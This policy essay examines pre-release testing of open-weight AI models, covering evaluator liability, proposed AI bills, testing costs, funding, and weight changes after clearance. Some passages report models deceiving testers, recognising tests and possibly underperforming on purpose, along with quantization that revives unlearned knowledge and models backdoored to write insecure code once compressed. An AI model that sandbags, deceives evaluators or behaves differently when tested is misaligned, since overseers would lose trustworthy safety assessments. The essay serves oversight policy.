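A second difficulty with causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If an adverse finding would only have been advisory, the developer might have published Larch-2 regardless. The criminal might also have used another equally capable model, so the lab's measurement of marginal risk could become its best defence.

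On these facts the lab would probably win. Its case would be weaker if the regulator's rule had required an attack using at least $1 million of computing and the lab, running late, had stopped at $200,000. In many states, breaking a safety rule meant to protect people like the victims is strong evidence of breach, and sometimes proves it outright.

The victims would still have to show that the rest of the attack would have exposed the danger. They could test this by having another team run the missing part on the same weights. That team should use only the methods and tools available on the day of clearance. Otherwise, a year of progress in fine-tuning would make the lab look careless even if it had tested the model carefully.

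### When the evaluator works for the government

If CAISI had cleared Larch-2, the families would have to sue the United States, which is possible only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits over federal employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function or duty". Cass (1987) found that the Supreme Court's early tests for this exception were so vague that lower courts' rulings were hard to predict. Two later cases made the exception's scope clearer.

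The first, *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), arose from a lavatory fire that killed most of the people on a passenger flight. The plaintiffs argued that federal officials had negligently certified the aircraft, although its lavatory waste bin did not meet the fire rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left most of the checking to manufacturers and spot-checked their work. The court unanimously held that the exception barred the claims, because deciding how much to check with limited staff was a policy judgement that courts should not second-guess.

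*Varig* changed the outcome of other cases. In *West v. F.A.A.* (vLex), a trial court had found that FAA staff caused a crash by negligently failing to fly a departure procedure at night before approving it. After *Varig*, the court reconsidered, decided the choice not to test was discretionary, and dismissed the claims.

The second case is *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz, a small child, caught severe polio from an oral vaccine. The family alleged that officials had violated federal law and policy, in part by licensing the vaccine without first receiving required test data. The U.S. Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to skip a step that the law requires.

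Courts now ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. In *866 F2d 287* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court stressed that having a choice isn't enough by itself for the exception to apply, though it is necessary. *Berkovitz* left open what happens when officials run the required check and get it wrong. The answer may depend on whether they were applying an objective scientific standard or weighing policy.

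The wording of a testing rule can therefore decide whether victims have a case at all. Compare two versions:

- "CAISI shall test the model using appropriate adversarial methods."
- "Before clearing a model, CAISI shall remove its refusals, fine-tune it with at least $1 million of computing, and run each simulated attack at least 30 times."

Suppose CAISI ran each attack three times and missed a danger that 30 runs would have revealed. Under the first version, its lawyers would cite *Varig* and probably win, while under the second, the victims would cite *Berkovitz*. LSU's *Ministerial Tasks* gives a simpler example of the second kind of duty, a health inspector who has to follow a checklist.

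An agency that writes its own rules has a reason to keep them vague. But a long checklist would also be a mistake, because evaluators would spend their time testing for last year's attacks. Congress could require the agency to set a short list of compulsory steps, update it every year, and leave the rest to the evaluators' judgement. The exception would still protect policy choices such as where to set the risk threshold, or which models get the full test when chips are scarce.

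Even if the government skipped a step in its evaluation, a company that lost money by trusting the clearance might not be able to recover damages. The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims for misrepresentation, and in 1961 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to reject a claim by a home buyer who had relied on a careless federal appraisal. The Act does not cover contractors' negligence either, so a private lab that tests models for CAISI would need its own legal protection.

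### Breast implants and a sinking ship

The private case most like Larch-2 concerns the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required an outside body to approve its breast implants and quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it. PIP then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hid this during TÜV's visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. PIP collapsed, leaving TÜV as the defendant that could pay damages. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too.

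Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what European law required:

- TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read PIP's business records.
- If it had evidence that the implants might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The rules existed to protect patients, but national law would decide whether patients could sue.

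National courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in a different case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. A French appeal court had cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. A central issue was whether auditors should have noticed from PIP's records that it was buying too little approved gel to fill all the implants it sold.

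An AI evaluator has one advantage over TÜV in that it tests the actual file the developer will publish. But a developer could train a model to do badly on tests, so the ruling on warning signs still matters. If a model writes excellent software but fails the easiest hacking tasks, a competent lab should wonder why. A testing rule could explicitly require further investigation whenever scores on related tasks are inconsistent.

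English courts have been less willing to hold inspectors liable, at least when the loss is commercial. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a cargo ship's hull cracked. A surveyor from a classification society, a non-profit body that inspects ships, first called for permanent repairs. When the owner objected, the surveyor accepted temporary ones, and the ship sank within days with cargo worth about $6 million. The law limited the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

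The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. The judges assumed the surveyor had been careless and the loss was foreseeable, but thought a duty would be unfair. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both carried insurance, and the judges thought another layer of liability would upset that arrangement. They also worried that societies working for public safety would become more defensive.

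Three years later, England's Court of Appeal refused to extend this reasoning to an inspector who had approved a small home-built aircraft in which a passenger was hurt, largely because the injury was physical and the passenger had no such bargain to rely on. The families in the Larch-2 case seem closer to that passenger than to the cargo owners, and the hospital is somewhere in between.

### What the AI bills say

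The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have made a licensed private assessor (IVO) immune from claims over any catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, pointed out that the draft offered this immunity even though it gave no agency the power to block a release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the immunity almost word for word, although Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* leaves it out. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill borrows from a law that protects makers of emergency drugs and vaccines. Roughly, the IVO must have acted for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and despite a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims would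 need clear and convincing evidence of this. Nobody could recover for property damage covered by the immunity, however great the loss.

An IVO that followed its obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. One that skipped a required test would lose that guarantee, but its victims would still have to prove intent. The evidence would probably be in the IVO's own files, which the victims could not demand until a judge had ruled on any request to dismiss the case. (The June draft would also have made them set out every element of the claim in detail at the start. The FRONTIER Act dropped that requirement.)

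The immunity also seems to apply to the wrong cases. It covers only catastrophes, such as an incident with at least 50 deaths, so it removes the threat of a lawsuit where carelessness does the most damage. If Larch-2 were covered and killed two patients, their families could probably still sue under ordinary state law, but if it killed 200, the IVO would almost certainly be immune. The sponsors do have a reason for this, because very large claims are what frighten labs and insurers away.

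The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but its section on IVOs sets daily fines only for developers. A dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

In California, the argument has been about protecting developers instead. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 changed repeatedly before it became law:

- March 2025: approval by a private certifier would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.
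- May 2025: courts would instead have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).
- January 2026: the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included any protection from liability.
- June 2026: a new clause provided that failing to meet a state standard would not by itself make anyone liable, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).
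- September 2026: the law as signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that meets a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

The final law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and it gives auditors no immunity. Some of the industry seems content with the lack of immunity, since companies that pay for an audit want to be able to rely on it. In a letter about a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups asked for auditors to face legal consequences for negligence.

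### How much should an evaluator risk?

Unlimited liability pushes evaluation labs towards failing any model they have doubts about. A lab that wrongly clears a model may face lawsuits from everyone the model harms. If it wrongly fails a harmless one, the developer loses some sales and the public never learns what it missed.

It may also keep good labs out of the market. Suppose a lab makes $200,000 profit on each evaluation, and one cleared model in 1,000 leads to a $1 billion judgment against it. (These numbers are invented.) The expected cost of each clearance is:

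$1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

That is five times the profit, so a wealthy firm would decline the work. A small lab with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $20,000 per clearance. It might take the work, and the victims of a disaster would then go largely uncompensated. With a $50 million cap, the wealthy firm's expected loss falls to $50,000, which it could afford.

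| Rule | Over-caution | Careless approval | Willingness to enter the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Little reason for it | Only the regulator and the lab's reputation discourage it | High, including among careless labs |
| Liability for negligence, no cap | Strong | Discouraged, but only up to what the lab owns | Low, except among labs with little to lose |
| Liability only for gross negligence or false statements | Mild | Deters reckless shortcuts but not ordinary sloppiness | Fairly high |
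| Liability for negligence, with a cap | Moderate | Discouraged up to the cap | Reasonable if the cap is affordable |
| Compulsory insurance, added to any form of liability | Insurers may press labs to fail borderline models | Insurers can inspect labs and charge careless ones more | Depends on whether anyone will sell the policy |

Insurance is the least certain of these. The EU's medical-device rules have long required certifiers such as TÜV to carry liability cover, and its AI Act requires the same of private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. But those insurers can study decades of claims about devices, and nobody has comparable figures for open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from policies, and want governments to decide quickly either way. (Two of the paper's co-authors work at a company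 that insures AI.)

The same paper recommends legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice, while "avoiding a liability gap". That seems right, and it suggests making an auditing lab liable, up to a cap and with compulsory insurance, if it skipped a required test, was grossly negligent or knowingly made a false statement. The lab would not be liable for an honest misjudgement, such as choosing a fine-tuning method that turned out to be second best. Rechecking a random sample of its work would catch ordinary carelessness before anyone was hurt, which is sooner than a lawsuit could.

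If developers' liability were capped, victims or taxpayers would bear the losses from a catastrophe above the cap, unless another fund covered them. US nuclear law has combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability since 1957. At first the government covered losses above the insurance, up to the limit. A 1975 amendment began to replace that cover with a pool that reactor operators would pay into after a serious accident. Developers of covered models could fund a similar pool.

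Developers may also want to sue evaluators over adverse findings, since a mistaken one could cost them millions. A fast appeal and a second test are better remedies than damages, because an evaluator that could lose a lawsuit to its largest potential customer would be strongly tempted to call a worrying result inconclusive.

### Should clearance protect the developer?

Legal protection can encourage developers to join a voluntary evaluation scheme. Under a mandate they have to take part anyway, so the case for protection has to rest on fairness. A developer that did everything the government asked can reasonably object to a jury deciding years later that it should have done more.

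For other products, US law differs on whether federal approval gives the maker a defence against state-law claims. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocked many such claims. A year later it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. The main reason was that Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for devices but not for drugs. Congress would have to decide whether to override them for open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such defence, and according to Rep. Trahan's summary, generally applicable state laws would survive.

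The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the first version of SB 813 would give certified companies little reason to keep looking for dangers. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either that company or the software's developer. The committee also expected certifiers competing for customers to lower their standards.

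The first objection is weaker for open weights after release, because the developer can do little about a danger it finds then. But it is stronger before release, because the developer knows what is in the training data, which tests the model nearly failed and how dangerous its own researchers managed to make the model. If clearance ended its liability, the developer would have less reason to mention anything the evaluator had not asked about.

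California's final wording is a good compromise. A jury could give a clearance considerable weight if the developer had disclosed everything it knew and the harm was of a kind the evaluator had tested for. The jury could give the clearance very little weight if the developer had hidden a bad result, or if the evaluator had tested for hacking but the model helped someone make a poison. The disclaimer in the developer's open licence would not block a victim's suit, because it binds at most the people who accepted the licence, and the victims did not accept it.

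## Can testing keep up with the pace of releases, and who would pay?

A testing lab that falls behind schedule may cut its attacks short, like the one that spent only $200,000 of the required $1 million on Larch-2. If developers have to wait for a result before publishing, slow testing also delays harmless models. How often this would happen depends on how many models are submitted, how long each test takes, and how many staff and chips the evaluators can afford.

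### How many models would be in testing at once

The 37 families of open-weight models that Paskov and colleagues reviewed for RAND came out over 16 months, or about 2.3 a month. A law might cover more models than that or fewer, but the count is a reasonable starting point. Little's law, a basic result about queues, turns it into a workload:

models in testing = models arriving per month × months each test takes

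With a 30-day test, evaluators would have about 2.3 models in testing on average. With a 90-day test, they would have about 7.

If each team takes 30 days per model and handles one at a time, three teams can just about keep up. But releases don't arrive evenly. Even if they came at random, five or more model families would come out in about one month in twelve. Standard queueing formulas suggest that, with random arrivals, a developer would wait about 13 days on average for one of the three teams to start. A fourth team would cut the average wait to two or three days. The four teams would be busy less than 60% of the time and could spend the rest rechecking results and building new tests.

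Releases probably cluster more than they would if their timing were random, because developers respond to each other. Two competing models came out while OpenAI was still comparing gpt-oss with existing models.

Counting families also understates the work, because many families include several models. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), a study of how well models correct faulty planning problems, used 14 open-weight models from seven developers, including two sizes each of gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) used 12 variants from Alibaba's Qwen series, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. An evaluator could save time by running the full attack on the most capable version and only screening the others, but it shouldn't ignore the small ones, since more people can run them.

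A capability threshold would greatly reduce the load. If screening flagged one model family in four for the full test (nobody has measured the real share), evaluators would do about 7 full tests a year instead of 28. Even if each test took 90 days, fewer than two would be in progress on average.

### What one evaluation might cost

No evaluator seems to have published what a full adversarial test of an open-weight model costs. The best available figure is for staff. A study of CAISI's costs by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, allows about $350,000 a year for each technical post, covering a $195,200 salary and overheads (Weinbaum and Tellis, 2026). The rest of this estimate relies heavily on assumptions.

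| Part of the evaluation | Low | High | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | $175,000 | $1.05 million | IFP's cost per post; assumes 6 people for one month, or 12 for three |
| Computing for adversarial fine-tuning | $1 million | $2 million | The $1 million attack budget suggested earlier; assumes up to twice that if an attack looks promising |
| Outside experts or a laboratory study | $50,000 | $2 million | Assumes 20 experts at $2,500 each, or a study with volunteers |
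| Total per model | about $1.2 million | about $5 million | |

A secure site would add a fixed cost, since it needs guards and staff with security clearances even when there is little testing to do. Assuming the site costs $5 million a year, testing all 28 families would cost roughly $39 million to $145 million a year in total. If all 28 were screened first, at an assumed $50,000 each, and only seven were fully tested, the total would fall to between $15 million and $41 million.

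These totals leave out the cost of developing the tests. IFP estimates that staff to develop evaluations and standards would cost a well-funded CAISI $24.6 million a year. Adding that brings the staged system's total to between about $40 million and $66 million.

Chips could be a tighter limit than money. At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 chip-hours, enough to run 150 H100s, the number needed to fine-tune all of GLM-5's weights, for 93 days. Finishing the same work in 30 days would take about 460 chips, or nearly 1,100 if 2.3 models were being tested at once. A company can rent more chips for a busy month, but a secure government site must already have them.

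Laboratory studies can also take too long to complete before a release. To find out whether a model helps beginners, researchers can give volunteers harmless biology tasks and let only some of them use it. If the volunteers need eight weeks, the study can't fit into a 30-day test at any price. An evaluator could instead run one or two such studies a year and use them to judge how likely other models with high written-test scores are to help beginners.

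The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors. Using them could reduce spending on a testing site, because they already have secure buildings. The Federation concedes that adding another assessor takes extra time and resources.

### What the evaluators have now

| | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including part of a loan | Unclear, but $15 million would pay for at most 43 technical posts at IFP's rate |
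| UK AISI | £60 million (about $80 million) a year planned until 2029/30 | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (about $55 million) by a 2025 count, though the period is unclear | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |

CAISI could not run even the staged system on its present budget. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its existing duties and $84 million to do all of them properly. Those duties include tracking foreign AI and helping to set international standards, as well as testing models.

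Even $84 million would not pay for a mandate on open weights, because IFP budgets only about $5.7 million for computing, or 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. That would cover five full attacks at $1 million each. Nobody has asked CAISI to attack every leading open-weight model, so this isn't an error in the estimate, but Congress would need to add money if it created that duty.

In its budget request for fiscal 2027, NIST asks for $27 million for CAISI, which would add 34 posts, and sets a target of eight published evaluation reports in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without the increase, the target is four or five. These figures understate CAISI's capacity, because it has done many more evaluations than it has published, but they also cover hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Congress was still working on the budget in June, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal,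 2026).

A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the agency would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Sexton also wants at least $100 million. By the estimates above, $100 million would cover a staged system and leave at least a third for CAISI's other work, but it might not be enough to test every model family fully.

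The British institute has a larger budget and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department. That is about one a month since it opened in late 2023, less than half the rate at which the model families in RAND's review were released. It could probably go faster, because much of its staff does research instead of routine testing. But DSIT (2025) plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there for four years, during which inflation would reduce its value further.

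The EU AI Office has more staff than UK AISI, but most of them don't test models. The staff figures are from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models together had 71 people in August 2026, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Europe can manage with fewer testers than a US mandate would need because developers have to arrange the tests themselves.

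### Why money alone won't fill the posts

Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent. Most of the new CAISI posts would pay much less than that maximum. NIST's request lists salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for the scientists who would run evaluations and for the two specialists in offensive hacking.

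The need for security clearances further limits who can do the testing. Clearances can take months, and people who aren't US citizens generally can't get them, which excludes many AI researchers working in the United States. It would make sense for uncleared staff to build the ordinary hacking tests and run the fine-tuning, so that the few cleared specialists can spend their time on weapons tests.

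Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This could work well, because someone might accept a pay cut for two years but not for twenty. But many evaluators would expect to return to the companies they were testing, so they would need a cooling-off period first, and a long one would deter the people CAISI wants to recruit.

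Britain has found it easier to hire than the EU AI Office has. It set up UK AISI outside much of the normal civil-service bureaucracy and gave it an initial £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the EU office's staff had moved to UK AISI. Public evaluators therefore compete for staff with each other as well as with companies, and one that gets more money can hire people away from another.

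Losing a few people also badly disrupts a small body. In October 2026 the White House planned to move three senior officials out of CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They may continue related work, but an evaluation programme with a few dozen staff can't easily replace three senior people in the middle of a test.

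### Taxes, fees or a levy

Taxpayers could fund the whole system, as they fund CAISI now. This would keep the evaluator independent of developers, and it is fair in that everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe. But a budget set by Congress doesn't automatically grow when developers release more models. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests improved a great deal.

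Revenue from a flat fee per test would grow with the workload. If every full test cost the developer $3 million, 28 tests would bring in $84 million. Meta could easily afford the fee, but a university might never publish another model. A flat fee would also encourage companies to release one large model instead of several small ones, regardless of which is more dangerous.

Scaling the fee to revenue fixes the first problem, but it works less well for a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing. The formula should therefore also count what the company spends on AI, as the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers do. If developers pay only when they submit a model, the evaluator's income still rises and falls with releases, and the evaluator would have to lay off specialists in a quiet year and then try to hire them back.

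An annual levy avoids this because covered developers pay whether or not they release anything. If they had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. The United States already funds its accounting oversight board similarly, mostly by charging listed companies according to their market value. Companies that offer only hosted access might reasonably object to paying for tests of their rivals' models unless the same evaluators test hosted models too. Chinese developers with no American business would pay nothing, but cloud companies that earn money from serving Chinese models could pay a share instead.

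### Lessons from drug reviews

The United States has charged companies for safety reviews for more than 30 years. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug makers, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA had used the money to hire many more reviewers. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the extra staff mattered much more than where the money came from. Tax funding might have worked as well if Congress had been willing to provide it.

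It is less clear whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The GAO found that about 3.5% of the drugs approved after the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% before, a difference too small to show much. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees themselves, and a law that lets a developer release a model when the evaluator runs late could cause similar problems.

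The FDA has also come to depend on the fees, which now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal. A company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, so it can't buy an approval, but the companies as a group have a strong say in what the agency works on. For the first ten years, the law did not let the FDA spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so its review of new drugs, which the companies wanted, grew faster than its monitoring.

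A levy for AI testing should therefore go into a general fund, and the regulator should not have to negotiate its testing standards with the companies that pay. Under the drug law, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps up a minimum level of its own funding, a safeguard worth copying. Without such a rule, Congress could cut CAISI's appropriation each time the levy brought in more. Taxes would be a better way to fund the weapons tests, because the government would want to be able to run them even if no American company published weights.

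### Who pays for a university's model?

A university or non-profit that gives its weights away has no sales revenue to cover the cost of a test. The FDA charged about $4.7 million for a full drug application in fiscal 2026, close to the top of the range estimated above for one AI evaluation, but it waives that fee for a small company's first drug. The US nuclear regulator exempts non-profit educational institutions from most of its charges. Both regulators still require exempt applicants to undergo safety review.

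The same approach would suit Apertus and similar projects. The levy would pay for their screening, and for the full test in the rare case that screening flagged one. The June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer. That threshold is a sensible way to decide who pays, but a poor basis for choosing whose weights to test.

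A company could abuse the waiver by funding a non-profit to publish a model for it, and the regulator would have to prevent this. Under the drug-fee waiver, a company's affiliates count towards whether it qualifies as small. An AI version should also count whoever paid for the training. Even a free test takes up staff time, because the developer has to answer questions and prepare files. The regulator might therefore let small projects submit only the weights and a short description unless screening finds a problem.

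### What cheaper testing would miss

Automation is the easiest way to test more models with the same staff. Evaluators already run large sets of tasks automatically, and UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for doing so. IFP warns that the scores can mislead unless someone also finds the best set-up for each model and reads hundreds of pages of its reasoning. A model may have passed by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. Automated tests are therefore better for screening models than for clearing one that came close to the limit.

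IFP also expects that a good set of tests could run for many years before needing major updates, which would free staff for other work. That looks optimistic, because OpenAI's hacking results for gpt-oss were out of date within a year, and evaluators can't use a test that every leading model passes to work out which one is the most dangerous.

Countries could also share the work. If the United States, Britain and the EU divided 28 model families equally, each would test nine or ten a year. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two of them can cooperate on a model that is already public. Sharing unreleased models is harder, as Britain found when the White House asked companies to withhold theirs. Countries that relied on each other's results would also repeat each other's mistakes, so a second country should redo at least the most important part of each test.

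Staged screening saves the most, and the EU may have little choice about it, because proportionality is a binding principle of EU law, as Mougán and colleagues note. But screening will sometimes miss a dangerous model. Suppose four dangerous families come out in a year and screening catches each one with a probability of 90%. The chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

Raising the catch rate to 98% would cut that to about 8%. The cheapest way to do so is probably to lower the score that triggers a full test, though more harmless models would then need one. Three extra full tests a year, at $1.2 million to $5 million each, would cost $3.6 million to $15 million.

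## What if the model changes between clearance and publication?

A clearance applies to one set of weights, but developers often keep working on a model while evaluators test it. In the first Larch-2 example, an engineer trained the model further a week before release, so the weights the developer planned to publish were not the ones that had passed.

Developers have ordinary reasons to change a model late. They may continue training, add safety training, fix a bug, compress the weights to run the model on cheaper hardware, or make several smaller models from one parent. Meta did several of these things with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it released in August 2026. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's download page for the compressed copies, Meta distilled the 30-billion-weight model from its much larger Muse Spark. Meta published the full-precision weights for computers with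 64 gigabytes of graphics memory, and two compressed copies for computers with 32 or 24. It later fixed a bug in the template, the text that surrounds a user's message when the model processes it, and told people to download the files again.

Meta did not repeat every test for each version. It found that compression lowered average scores by 0.2% and 1.0% on 15 common benchmarks, but the benchmarks measured accuracy, not whether the model still refused harmful requests. Meta tested Glimmer on biology and chemistry but inferred its hacking rating, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark.

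That inference is reasonable, but a smaller model doesn't lose all its parent's abilities equally. Glimmer scored 86.5% on the WMDP biology questions, while Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives 88.4% for the first Muse Spark. The gap was much larger on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, where Glimmer scored 37.0% and the first Muse Spark scored 49.7%.

### When evaluators had a different version

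In April 2025 Meta submitted a conversation-tuned version of its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. That version ranked second, but the version people could download ranked 32nd when the site added it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise Llama 4's benchmark scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would have the opposite incentive, to submit a weaker version than the one it publishes.

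Most mismatches are more innocent. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and concluded, largely from its own tests, that the released version was much better. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, Apollo also tested a near-final version of Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined.

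Other outside testers found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI service before launch. Such findings are a good reason to change a hosted product after a test, but people who download a model's weights don't get fixes made in the service.

### The gaps for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that Moonshot changed the model in those 12 days. But someone who tested the hosted version in October can't be certain it was the same model people downloaded in November, because users of a hosted model see only its answers, not its weights.

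Comparing the answers of two versions of a model can reveal some differences between them. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the published weights, and 11 gave detectably different answers.

Meta's Muse Spark changed before its weights were published. Meta opened hosted access to version 1.1 on July 9, 2026, and to version 1.2 on August 5, according to Enterprise DNA. Five days later, Meta promised to publish the weights of 1.2 within a few weeks, as reported in Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). It released them as Muse Spark Open on October 15, 71 days after the hosted launch of 1.2.

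Meta's engineers explain in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that they gave the open version more safety training because people would run it without the hosted service's protections. The change was sensible, but a clearance issued in August would have applied to a different file from the one released. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met Meta's own release thresholds. The model card gave detailed results, but the full evaluation report was not yet out when the weights went online.

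Even if the weights had stayed the same, a test for hosted access might not have been enough. In its April report on the first Muse Spark, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights, which is no longer true once a model's weights are published.

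Meta promised further reports on versions that might carry different risks. According to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta ran only a "targeted subset" of the original tests on Muse Spark Contemplating, which coordinates several agents and reasons for longer. Partial retesting saves a lot of effort, but under a mandate the evaluator should choose which tests to repeat.

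### Checking that it is the same file

The hashes that secure enclaves use to identify software can also show whether the published file is the one the evaluator tested. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

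The evaluator would calculate a hash of the weights when they arrived, and the regulator would print it in the clearance so that anyone could compare it with the published file's hash. This needs no special chips, and Hugging Face already displays SHA-256 hashes for large files.

Matching hashes show that the files are the same, which would have ruled out a switch like the one with Llama 4. They don't show how well the evaluator tested the model, because a hash depends only on the file's contents.

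If the hashes differ, something has changed, but the change may not matter. Glimmer's template is inside the same file as its compressed weights, so fixing the template would change the hash even if every weight stayed the same. Converting the weights to another file format would also change the hash. An evaluator can avoid some false alarms by hashing the weights separately from the template and other settings.

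The clearance should also list every file in the release. Otherwise a developer could publish the cleared weights with a small file of added weights that changes how the model behaves, and the main file would still match the one that was cleared.

### How compression can undo a safeguard

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. Compressing a weight to 4 bits leaves only 16 values, so the software rounds the weight to the nearest one.

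Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. They used unlearning methods to make models forget certain news articles and books. With methods designed to keep them useful, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

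The likely reason is that unlearning changes each weight only slightly. Suppose a weight was 0.42 before unlearning and 0.44 after it, and compression rounds to the nearest tenth. Both become 0.4, so compression erases the change that unlearning made. Compression to 8 bits rounds much more finely and had little effect in these tests.

Compression is often harmless, though. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that models compressed to 4 bits largely kept their original behaviour on tests of qualities such as fairness and privacy. Compressing to 3 bits or deleting half of the weights did much more damage. The risk is probably greatest for safeguards that consist of many tiny changes to the weights, which may include a short round of safety training just before release.

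Someone can also exploit compression deliberately. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once compressed with common tools. Testing only the full-precision file would have missed this.

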